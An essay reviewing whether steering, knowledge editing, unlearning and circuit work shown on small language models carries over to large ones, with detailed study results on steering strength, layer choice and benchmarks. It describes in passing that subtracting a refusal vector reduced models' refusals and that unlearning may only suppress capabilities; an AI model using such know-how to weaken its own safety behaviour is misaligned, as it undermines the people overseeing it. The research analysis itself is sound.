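# Do Small-Model Demonstrations Overstate How Controllable Large Language Models Are?

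## The claim and the four kinds of control it concerns

Internal control of a language model means changing its behavior by altering its activations or chosen weights, rather than rewording the prompt or retraining the model broadly. Researchers have used it to make models less prone to flattery, replace single facts, remove knowledge of hazardous subjects, and switch off the parts that carry out a particular task. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers first demonstrated most of it on models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Some critics think those demonstrations raised false hopes, though they do not all mean the same thing by that.

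The dispute matters because some safety plans rely on internal control of the strongest models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists steering models away from harmful outputs and removing dangerous capabilities among the intended uses of such control. If the methods work only on small models, those plans lack something they need.

### Inside a transformer

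Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights, which stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each prompt. A change to the weights therefore persists across prompts, but a change to the activations must be reapplied each time the model runs.

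The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads work in parallel to move information between positions in the text, for instance from a name at the start of a sentence to the place where the model uses it again. The MLP then works on each position separately, expanding the vector into a larger set of neurons, applying a nonlinear function and shrinking the result back. Researchers often find factual recall in the MLPs.

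Attention heads and MLPs do not replace the vector they read. They add to it, and the running total is the residual stream. If h₀ is a token's starting vector, then after L layers, leaving aside some rescaling,

h_L = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L).

Because the total is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one component contributed, remove it, or add a vector of their own. Many methods also assume that the model represents a feature, meaning a property of the text such as its language or tone, as a direction in this space.

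### What each kind of control changes

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. Usually, a researcher runs two contrasting sets of examples through the model, such as honest and sycophantic replies, and records the residual stream at one layer. The steering vector v is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. During generation, the researcher adds αv to each activation at that layer, where the multiplier α is the steering strength. The weights don't change, so the model returns to its old behaviour once the researcher stops adding the vector.

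Knowledge editing changes chosen weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact and otherwise behaves as before. ROME, a well-known method from 2022, first locates where the fact seems to be stored. It adds noise to the input, restores the original activation of one MLP at a time, and selects the MLP whose restoration best recovers the old answer. It then changes that MLP's output weights from W to W + ΔW, where ΔW is a small correction chosen to favour the new answer.

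Unlearning trains a model to stop showing certain knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Some related methods skip the training and edit the weights directly. PISCES, for example, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. PISCES finds the features tied to a concept and edits them out of the MLP weights. Barez and colleagues warn that conventional unlearning tends to suppress a capability without eliminating it, so the capability can return under the right conditions.

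A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task, such as working out who receives the object in a sentence about two people. Researchers look for circuits partly by ablation, in which they replace a component's contribution with zero or an average to see what depends on it. After finding a circuit, they can use it for control by disabling, strengthening or rewriting its parts.

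These methods require very different amounts of understanding. Building a steering vector takes only two sets of examples, whereas altering a circuit requires a map of it. The argument that large models are too complicated to map is therefore a serious objection to control through circuits but a much weaker one to steering. Barez and colleagues also point out that even identifying a mechanism correctly and testing it causally does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour it produces.

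### How big the models are, and who can test them

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it became a standard subject for circuit research. It has 124 million parameters, 12 layers of 12 attention heads each (144 in total), and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Many experiments on steering, editing and unlearning use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a typical example, has 32 layers of 32 heads each and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads each (5,120 in total) and a residual stream twice as wide as the 8B model's.

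"Small" here means up to about 10 billion parameters, and "large" means 30 billion or more. An 8-billion-parameter model is therefore small, although it is more than sixty times the size of GPT-2 small. A production model is one that a company serves to the public. Companies usually do not disclose the sizes of these models.

Outsiders can rarely test production models. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which restricts them to models whose weights are public. This is awkward because worry about powerful proprietary models motivates much of the research. Companies can examine their own models, and Anthropic analysed Claude's internal activations during a safety audit. For everyone else, the evidence comes from open models. Some of these have far more than 70 billion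 parameters, but cost keeps most detailed work well below that size. Training one kind of feature-extracting network on a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, according to Barez and colleagues.

### Three claims that run together

The claim that small-model demonstrations overstate control may mean that the same method has less effect on a larger model. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, gives three reasons to expect difficulty at 70 billion parameters and above. First, more layers and heads can combine in more ways, so inspecting heads one by one becomes infeasible. Second, superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions and the features overlap slightly, may be more severe, which would make single features harder to isolate. Third, each output token may depend on many heads across many layers, so that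 no single head accounts for much of it.

These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they mostly concern how hard it is to find the right thing to change, not how much effect the change has. The survey also presents the point about superposition as a hypothesis. The direct test is to run one method on models of several sizes. Researchers have done this for steering, with mixed results.

A different complaint is that the published successes come from easy tests on hand-picked small models, and so would mislead readers even if size made no difference. Orgad and colleagues make much of this case. Many mechanistic studies look at the prediction of a single next token, while people use language models to write long passages. If a steering vector changes one token in a multiple-choice answer but fails over a full paragraph, the multiple-choice result overstates control even for the small model.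 Many studies also compare a new interpretability method only with other interpretability methods, which they liken to "grading on a curve". When the AxBench benchmark included ordinary alternatives, prompting and fine-tuning often beat the interpretability methods at steering.

The remaining claim is that results on small models do not predict results on large ones in either direction. A method might fail at 1 billion parameters and work at 70 billion, or the reverse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another survey, says it is uncertain whether techniques developed on smaller models transfer to the most advanced systems, and notes that large models have capabilities that smaller ones lack. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) says more generally that the field has no clear principles for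 deciding when a finding about one model should hold for another, or even when two models contain "the same" circuit.

Trott also ran a small test of what carries over between models, using Pythia, an open family of models trained on the same data. The test covered four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting point. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training across all models, around step 1,000, or after roughly 2 billion tokens. Their location was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more sharply, and their strongest such heads gave more attention to the preceding token.

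So an intervention aimed at a particular head in a particular layer may not work even on a second training run of the same model. A method that searches for its target in each model is more likely to work. I wouldn't conclude much more from the result, because the largest model in the study has about one-seventeenth as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model, and Trott measured where the heads attend but didn't test what they contribute to the output.

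Keeping the claims separate helps because some of them conflict. If control weakened steadily with size, small-model results would predict large-model results quite well once adjusted downward, which contradicts the claim that they predict nothing. The complaint that the tests are too easy is compatible with either claim, and the remedy is better tests for both small and large models.

### Who argues what

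The best-known sceptics are Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), who wrote *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* shortly after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expressed optimism about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They mainly argue that a language model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody understands such systems by tracing their smallest parts. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. A compressed explanation would also leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

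On size, they say that work on relatively small models might not scale, citing as an example a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. This is decent evidence that such work takes a lot of effort and gives partial results. It is weaker evidence about size, because a similar group of components in a small model might also perform worse after the same change.

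Hendrycks and Hiscott favour one approach to internal control, representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and includes steering. They report using it to make models more honest and more robust to attack, and to remove knowledge of dangerous subjects. They are sceptical of circuits and of the hope that detailed understanding will lead to control, though readers sometimes take them to be sceptical of internal control in general. Their argument from compression seems to me to prove less than they want, because it counts against explaining a whole model, which isn't necessary for changing one behaviour.

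Other researchers accept much of the criticism of past work and want to scale the methods up. In the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov says the field has so far focused on simple tasks and small models and takes a lot of labour. Belinkov proposes automation, including AI agents that carry out the analysis, as well as better algorithms and shared benchmarks. The talk also gives examples of control that already works in some form, such as altering particular MLP neurons to stop a model producing memorised personal information.

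Geiger is more critical of steering in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*. Anyone who wants an angry model can prompt for one or fine-tune on angry text, and Geiger thinks researchers have yet to establish a setting where steering is the better choice. One candidate is a prompt overloaded with a thousand instructions, some of which steering could replace. For scaling up, Geiger wants researchers to fix their criteria for success in advance and to train their tools on the results of interventions. Sparse autoencoders learn only from activations recorded during ordinary runs. These criticisms have little to do with model size and would also apply to a 1-billion-parameter model.

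Defenders of small-model research answer that small models let researchers learn what a correct explanation looks like. If the task is simple enough, researchers know the right computation beforehand and can sometimes trace the learned one in full, so they can catch a bad method. They can then test which principles still hold in larger models. Google Research's *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, which reverse-engineers the solution that a tiny model learns, concedes that the use of such techniques on the largest models is not yet clear, but argues for starting small anyway. Trott also favors beginning with simple cases, because findings that do not carry over between nearly identical models are unlikely to carry over elsewhere.

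I find this persuasive as a defence of the research, and defenders grant that some mechanisms may appear only at scale. But it doesn't justify assuming that a steering vector or an edit that works at 1 billion parameters will work at 70 billion. Someone has to repeat the experiment on the larger model, so Orgad and colleagues propose transfer between model sizes as one of the tests an interpretability result should pass.

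## What a fair comparison between model sizes requires

Anyone repeating a steering experiment on a larger model has to choose a strength, a layer, a token to read the vector from, a behaviour to change and a way of scoring it. If those choices happen to suit one model better, the results will differ even when both models are equally easy to control. Most of the evidence on this comes from steering, but the points about headroom and tuning also apply to editing and unlearning.

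### Dose

Steering adds αv to an activation h. How much this disturbs the model depends on the length of αv compared with the length of h. Their ratio is the relative dose:

r = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖,

where the bars denote a vector's length. Take an invented example. A steering vector has length 10 in both a small model and a large one, but the activations have length 50 in the small model and 150 in the large one. With α = 1, the relative dose is 10/50 = 0.20 in the small model and 10/150 ≈ 0.07 in the large one. The large model will probably change less, and a researcher who looks only at α will conclude that it is harder to steer. Raising α to 3 in the large model would make the doses equal.

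Real models can differ by much more than this. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, used α = 2 in a Llama model and α = 60 in a Qwen model to reach the same relative dose. Much of that gap came from quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Activations in the four-bit Qwen model had a typical length of about 430, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models. Without quantisation, an α of about 7 would have been enough. Researchers often quantise large models and run small ones at full precision, so when they compare models at equal α, they could mistake an effect of quantisation for an effect of size.

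The right α also doesn't change with size in a consistent direction. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) generally chose ranges of α that ran from the first visible change in a model's answers to incoherence. For one version of their method, the range fell from 0.55–1 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.4–0.58 on Llama-3.1-70B, but rose from 6–9.5 to 15–21 between Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. They also added a vector at nearly every layer, with 31 additions in the 8B model and 79 in the 70B model. A relative dose calculated for one layer doesn't account for these repeated additions.

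Two papers calculate the dose in slightly different ways, both far better than using raw α. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) divides the length of the added vector by the average length of unsteered activations at the same layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the vector to each activation, so the dose is exactly the same fraction of the activation's length for every token.

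Ignoring the dose can also make large models look easier to steer. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, built vectors for concepts such as Paris and tested them on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With a fixed α, a fixed layer and a simple score based on the first word of the answer, steerability rose steadily with size. But the length of the raw vector relative to the activations varied between 0.12 and 0.27, with no clear relation to size. They then fixed the relative dose, chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and tested them on another, and used a stricter score that compared related words with words for a rival concept such as Tokyo. The effect now grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73), so they could not distinguish it from no growth.

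Wu and colleagues call the original trend an artefact, which may be a little strong. When they kept the stricter score but went back to raw doses and a fixed layer, the slope was +0.22 and also not significant, so correcting the dose and layer did not shrink the estimated slope. With only five models, it is safer to conclude that the original trend depended on how they measured it, and that a moderate real increase remains possible.

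The choice of layer can also create a false trend. When Wu and colleagues steered every Qwen3 model two-thirds of the way through its layers, the share of concepts that passed their tests was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest, which could easily be read as a collapse. When they used the layer chosen by the search, about 80% of the way through every model, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. The best depth also varies between model families. Raj found that the best layer was 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. Reusing the Llama setting would have made the Qwen model look harder to steer than it is.

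### Comparing whole curves

Steering two models at the same relative strength may not affect them equally, because the effect does not change linearly with strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of the response in a simplified model and checked it on eleven language models. As the steering strength α grows, the probability of a single related word usually rises, peaks and falls. The probability that the concept appears somewhere in the answer mostly follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If two models have the same S-shaped curve but one curve rises at a higher strength, testing both at a single strength might place one model near the bottom of its curve and the other near the top.

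Very strong steering also makes the prompt irrelevant. A transformer rescales its final activation before predicting the next word, so once αv is much longer than everything else in the sum, only the direction of v affects the output. The model gets worse at predicting ordinary text well before that point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, for small α, this harm grows roughly with α², so doubling a small α makes it about four times as large.

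This suggests comparing models at the same loss of accuracy instead of the same strength, and Raj has a procedure for doing so. It chooses the layer only by its effect on the behaviour. Then it tries a range of strengths and discards any that might lower accuracy on three general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by more than a set limit, judged by the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. From the remaining strengths, it picks the one with the largest effect on the behaviour and tests it, unchanged, on new questions.

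Raj applied this to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. The average gain in behaviour was almost the same on the new questions (0.124) as during tuning (0.125), but the limit on damage held less well. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings passed both the behaviour test and the damage test on new questions, compared with 40 of 55 with a limit of three points. The procedure also protects only the abilities someone thinks to include, which is why separate benchmarks of side effects exist. Under the three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not among the three benchmarks, fell by about 10 points on average.

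### Headroom

A model that already refuses 95% of harmful requests can gain at most 5 percentage points from a vector that promotes refusal, while one that refuses 60% can gain up to 40. If a model shows a behaviour with probability p before steering, steering can raise that probability by at most 1 − p and lower it by at most p. A large model that has had more safety training may therefore show a smaller gain only because it already refused more often.

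One correction is to report the share of the headroom that steering used:

g = (p′ − p) / (1 − p),

where p′ is the probability after steering towards the behaviour. Suppose steering takes a small model from 60% to 80% and a large one from 95% to 97.5%. The gains are 20 points and 2.5 points, but g is 0.5 in both cases.

Another correction is to measure the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In many steering tests, the model chooses between two answers, and the steering vector changes the gap between their scores, which is the log-odds. Increasing the gap by 1 raises the probability of the target answer from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. The two corrections can give different results, so a careful study would also report the raw starting rates.

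Models can have room to improve and still gain nothing from a method, as *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) shows with DoLa, which is meant to make answers more factual. On a test of choosing the correct continuation of a news passage, the seven small models scored between 51% and 76% without DoLa, and the three large models between 82% and 85%. DoLa raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 from 58% to 63% but Llama 3 70B only from 85% to 86%. The smaller gain may reflect Llama 3 70B's high starting score, but Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both started at 76% and gained nothing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2 70B started at only 37% and fell to 34%.

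### Tuning effort

Researchers usually develop a method on a small model because experiments on it take less compute, then apply the method to a large model with few changes. They may have spent weeks adjusting the method for the small model and perhaps an afternoon adjusting it for the large one. This difference matters a lot because steering is very sensitive to details.

Davarmanesh and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 512 concepts from a study in *Science*. The concepts fall into five classes: fears, moods, famous people to imitate, fields of expertise and places to love. To build a vector for a concept such as fear of marriage, they gave the model 400 general statements to comment on, half of them with an instruction to play someone with that fear. They recorded activations at one token near the end of each prompt and trained a simple model to tell the two halves apart, which gave them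 the vector to add to the activations. They then asked the steered model five questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept.

Every prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, including an opening and a closing marker. Steering succeeded on about 75% of fears when the activations were read from the opening marker, but on only 9% to 12% when they were read from one of the next three tokens and nothing else changed. A researcher who happened to use one of those three tokens could have reported that fears are almost impossible to steer. For moods, the closing marker worked better than the opening one, with 99% success against 73%.

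The *Science* study that supplied the concepts always used the closing marker, which gave an average of 49.3% across the five classes. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, at each layer, the token that attended most strongly to the instruction, and the average rose to 78.2%. They then graded the training label of each prompt containing the instruction by how strongly the chosen token attended to the instruction, rather than labeling all such prompts 1. This raised the average to 94.8%.

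Success rates would be lower in practice than these percentages, because the scoring keeps the best answer to each question across all the strengths tried, while a real user would have to choose a strength in advance. The improvement with graded labels is still real. They had ten strengths to choose from on this model and the plain labels had only six, but giving the plain labels the longer list made little difference.

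The results on larger models show what this does to a size comparison:

| Training labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (1 or 0) | 78.2% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| Graded by attention | 94.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |

Llama-3.1-70B is about 5 points easier to steer than the 8B model with plain labels, but about 22 points harder with graded labels. Both results come from the same paper, with the same concepts and the same judge. Tripling the number of training statements brought the 70B model's success rate with graded labels back up to 84.3%, so part of the apparent difficulty was due to a shortage of data. Since better tuning nearly doubled the success rate on a single 8-billion-parameter model, a 20-point gap between sizes is weak evidence that size affects controllability unless both models had a similar amount of tuning.

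No one can search every option on a 70-billion-parameter model. A workable compromise is to run the same search on each model, choose settings on one set of examples and report results on another. It also helps to test random vectors of the same length. In Raj's experiments these had almost no effect on the target behaviours, which rules out the explanation that any large enough disturbance would have produced the same effect.

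### Choice of model

Models of different sizes usually also differ in training data, architecture and instruction training. A study that compares one small model with one large model cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size. Da Silva and colleagues ran three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and showed that the results depend heavily on which models are tested.

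DoLa, the factuality method, compares the next-word probabilities at the final layer with those the model would give at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen. It adjusts output probabilities and leaves the activations alone. The DoLa paper reported results only for Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed a gain on Llama 1 7B, from 26% to 32% on TruthfulQA. Of the nine other models they tested, Pythia 6.9B improved by 3 points, five stayed the same and three got worse. DoLa failed on both Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B, so a comparison of only Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 70B would have suggested that the method works on small models and fails on large ones, even though it also failed on a model the same size as Llama 1 7B.

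They suggest a reason that has little to do with model size. DoLa relies on correct answers gaining probability gradually through the layers. In the models they examined, correct and incorrect answers both stayed improbable and then jumped at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an early one did little to distinguish them.

Function vectors and task vectors, the other two methods, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. For instance, a user might show a model five pairs of opposites before asking for the opposite of a new word. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream when the prompt contains no examples. The task vector method is simpler, because the researcher just copies the activation at one layer from a prompt with examples and uses it to overwrite the activation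 in a prompt without them.

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the model's five-example performance in 20% of model-task pairs. This share rose to 52% after a search over the layer, the number of heads and the strength of the vector. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of pairs, with only the layer to choose. These figures are optimistic because they count the best setting for each pair.

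Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, while results on smaller models varied widely. Seven models is a small sample, and some of them are medium-sized, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that control weakens with size. Instruction training improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse, so a comparison between a small base model and a large chat model could favor either model depending on the method. The researchers also found no clear pattern linking the failures to architectural differences, such as the number of layers or heads.

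The most useful design compares several sizes from one model family, trained on similar data and at the same stage of training. Even then, as Wu and colleagues point out about the Qwen3 models, each size is a separate training run, so differences in training may still be mistaken for effects of size.

### Choice of target

Some behaviours are easier to steer than others at any size. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the SteerEval benchmark to test how much the precision of the request matters. It sets targets at three levels. A broad target might be to make the writing more redundant. The middle level sets out how to do that, for instance by restating each point in other words. The finest level specifies exact wording, such as "i.e." after an opening bracket.

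An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target, for following the user's request and for fluency, and Xu and colleagues combined the three scores so that a failure on any one lowered the total. On Gemma-2-9B, the ordinary difference-of-averages vector scored 2.76 on broad targets and 0.07 on the finest ones. RePS, a method that trains the vector on preferred and rejected answers, fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting stayed at about 3.0 throughout. Increasing the ordinary vector's strength did not fix its low scores on the finest targets, and for most of them the search for the best strength selected the weakest setting.

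In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found part of the same pattern. They tried to steer three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters into obeying five rules about form without stating the rule in the prompt. Every internal method failed completely on the most exact rule, which was to end with the sentence "Hope this helps!" Writing in lowercase was easier. Precision doesn't fully explain the difficulty, since ending on any question was also hard, especially for the Llama and Gemma models, even though that rule leaves the wording open. Timing may be part of the reason, because lowercase applies to every word, while an ending has to appear at a specific point and a constant vector doesn't indicate when. Averaged over the five rules, the best internal method succeeded 28% to 39% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 90% to 96% for prompting.

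Neither benchmark includes a large model, so neither shows whether precise targets become harder or easier to reach as models get larger. They do show that comparing a broad target on a small model with a precise one on a large model would produce a gap even if size had no effect.

The form of the test also matters. Raj chose steering settings using questions with two possible answers, then had the same steered models write freely. For flattery, the written answers moved as intended, scoring 1.35 on a four-point scale when steered away from it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered towards it. For made-up facts, the score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. Cai and colleagues saw a related problem with software tools. One steering method slightly beat prompting at Qwen3-8B's first decision, about whether to use a tool, ask for more information or decline (42.0% against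 40.5%). It did much worse than prompting when the model also had to complete the next step correctly (16.3% against 24.5%).

### What to hold fixed

A sound comparison between model sizes would keep these the same, or measure and report the difference:

- **Dose:** the relative dose at each steered layer, the number of layers steered and the permitted loss of other abilities, with results for a range of strengths.
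- **Headroom:** the starting rate of the behaviour, or a measure of change that allows for it.
- **Tuning:** the amount of training data and the search over tokens, layers and strengths, with separate examples for the final test.
- **Models:** the family, stage of training and numerical precision, with several sizes in each family.
- **Target and test:** the behaviour, how exactly the test specifies it, the form of the answer and the method of scoring.

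## Steering vectors tested on models of different sizes

Few studies have run one steering method on several sizes of the same model family, and their results conflict. Steering weakened with size in Llama 2 and OLMo 2, had the same peak effect in two sizes of Llama 3, and strengthened slightly with size in the small Pythia models. A study in *Science* found larger models easier to steer, but its larger models were also newer. None meets every condition for a fair comparison, and differences in how steering strength was set and answers were scored could explain much of the disagreement.

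### Contrastive activation addition

Most of these studies use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023, or compare other methods with it. CAA is a specific recipe for building a steering vector from a difference of averages:

1. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers. In one pair about refusal, a user asks for help stealing money, and the two options are (A) a refusal and (B) a list of tips. One copy of the prompt ends with "(A)" and the other with "(B)".
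2. The model reads both copies, and the researcher records the residual stream at the last token of each, at every layer. Attention lets that token collect information from the whole prompt.
3. At each layer ℓ, the researcher subtracts the activation for the unwanted answer from the activation for the wanted one, then averages over all N pairs:

   v_ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_ℓ(xᵢ⁺) − h_ℓ(xᵢ⁻)]

4. While the model answers new questions, the researcher adds the vector at the same layer:

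   h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + αv_ℓ

   A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away.

Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so the subtraction removes most of what the activations encode about stealing or money. Averaging across pairs then removes what is specific to individual pairs. If the refusal were always option (A), the vector would partly represent the letter A, so researchers need to vary which letter goes with the behaviour.

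The simplest test uses more two-option questions and counts how often the model picks the answer that shows the behaviour. Researchers usually repeat this test at every layer and keep the layer that works best. Some instead add a vector at every layer, so they don't have to search for the best one.

### One strength or many

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They steered one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. The largest change shrank as the models grew, and they summarised the decline with a fitted curve:

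y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x),

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion.

Three models are too few to establish a scaling law. The curve has three adjustable numbers, so a good fit to three models is almost no evidence that the formula is right. Testing the formula would take at least a fourth model size. Even if we accept the curve, it puts nearly all of the decline between 7 and 13 billion parameters and almost none between 13 and 70 billion. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, it predicts changes in probability greater than 1, which are impossible.

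Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after the steered layer, but they did not test this idea. A simpler possible explanation is that the vector was smaller relative to the activations in larger models, since they set its length from the average difference between paired activations and did not vary it further. They list stronger vectors and steering at several layers as future experiments.

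The models' refusal rates before steering may also have affected the result, since a model that already refuses often has less room to refuse more. At all three sizes, subtracting the vector reduced refusals more than adding it increased them. Ali and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and had already pushed these models towards refusing.

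A later study that also involved Ali varied the steering strength. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct towards personality traits, political bias and safety-related traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They built the vectors from a set of two-option questions that Anthropic published and tested them on other questions from the same set. They chose the best layer for each model (layer 15 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 29 of 80 in the 70B model), then tried strengths from −10 to +10.

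Both models reached the same peak effect, averaged over the traits. Steering increased the share of matching answers at strengths from 0 to 2 in the 8B model and from 0 to 6 in the 70B model. Beyond those strengths, the share fell as the models began to produce gibberish. Hao and colleagues say the 70B curve looks like a horizontally stretched version of the 8B curve.

If the stretch is roughly threefold, testing both models at a strength of 1 would make steering seem weaker in the larger one. This could explain much of the decline in Llama 2, but it may not explain all of it, because the two model families were trained differently and refusal may not behave like the average of these traits.

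The peak change also varied widely around its average, with a standard deviation across behaviours of 10.1 percentage points in the 8B model and 9.5 points in the 70B model. Hao and colleagues take the smaller figure as a sign that the larger model is more robust, but a difference of 0.6 points between two models is weak evidence for that.

They also tried a cruder vector, built from one pair of general descriptions, such as seeking control over decisions and deferring to humans. It worked poorly on the two-option questions, though somewhat better in the 70B model, where adding it at least moved answers in the intended direction. Vectors built from many examples became reliable at around 80 to 100 examples and improved little after that.

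### Side effects and unfamiliar prompts

Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to the damage steering causes. Their main evidence is a coherence score from Llama 3 70B, which rated steered answers for grammar and sense. These ratings fell much faster for the 8B model as steering strength increased.

Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, point the other way. These are the average changes from the unsteered score at a strength of 2, for vectors built from different numbers of examples:

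| Examples used | 1 | 5 | 21 | 55 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7% | +3.2% | +2.1% | +3.2% | +3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0% | −9.0% | −13.8% | −7.4% | −8.4% |

The larger model lost more in every column, even though a strength of 2 is at the top of the 8B model's useful range and only a third of the way up the 70B model's. The 70B model would need a higher strength to show the same behavioural effect, and that would probably increase its loss. Steering a model towards a trait such as extraversion should not improve its exam results, so the 8B model's gains are odd, and the exact figures should be read with some caution.

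The two measures can both be right, because a steered model may keep writing fluent sentences while choosing more wrong answers, and a coherence rating will miss those errors. Still, the exam results undercut the general claim that steering damages large models less.

Steering did not work well in either model on unfamiliar prompts. Hao and colleagues generated 540 questions meant to resemble those a deployed model might receive. Half offered a choice between two courses of action, and half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Llama 3 70B rated the answers for the target behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. Vectors built from the original two-option questions made no clear difference at either model size.

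So the equal peaks in the 8B and 70B models apply to a narrow test. Some vectors also work in free writing, as Raj's flattery vectors did in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But an engineer whose vector worked on two-option questions would still have to test it on real conversations, even with a larger model.

### Scoring whole answers

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested steering on longer answers. They wanted models to produce faulty answers for training classifiers that detect such faults. The four target faults were toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness (contradicting a supplied document or adding claims it does not support).

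The researchers compared OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For each target, they built vectors from 128 pairs of examples using four methods: contrastive activation addition (CAA), CAA with the vector scaled to length 1, logistic regression, and recursive feature machines, a nonlinear method. They added a vector at every layer, tried ten strengths, and generated 256 tokens per answer.

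Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each answer showed the target. A separate model scored coherence, and a vocabulary measure captured how varied the wording was. After putting success s, coherence c and diversity d on a common scale, the researchers combined them with a harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d).

One bad score pulls this mean down sharply. An answer that scores 0.9 for success, 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for diversity gets about 0.25, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.63. This suits the purpose because a classifier learns little from many nearly identical toxic sentences.

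The four targets and four methods made 16 configurations. On the combined score, the 7B model did significantly better in 8, the 32B model did significantly better in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. Sixteen tests at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain the 7B model's lead. However, the configurations are not independent, because they all use the same two models. The 7B model also scored higher on success alone, so its lead did not depend on including diversity.

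This is the broadest evidence that steering gets worse with model size, but Deshpande and colleagues compared the models at the same ten strengths, not the same relative doses. The 32B model has more layers, so it received more additions, and its best range could lie above or below the one they tested.

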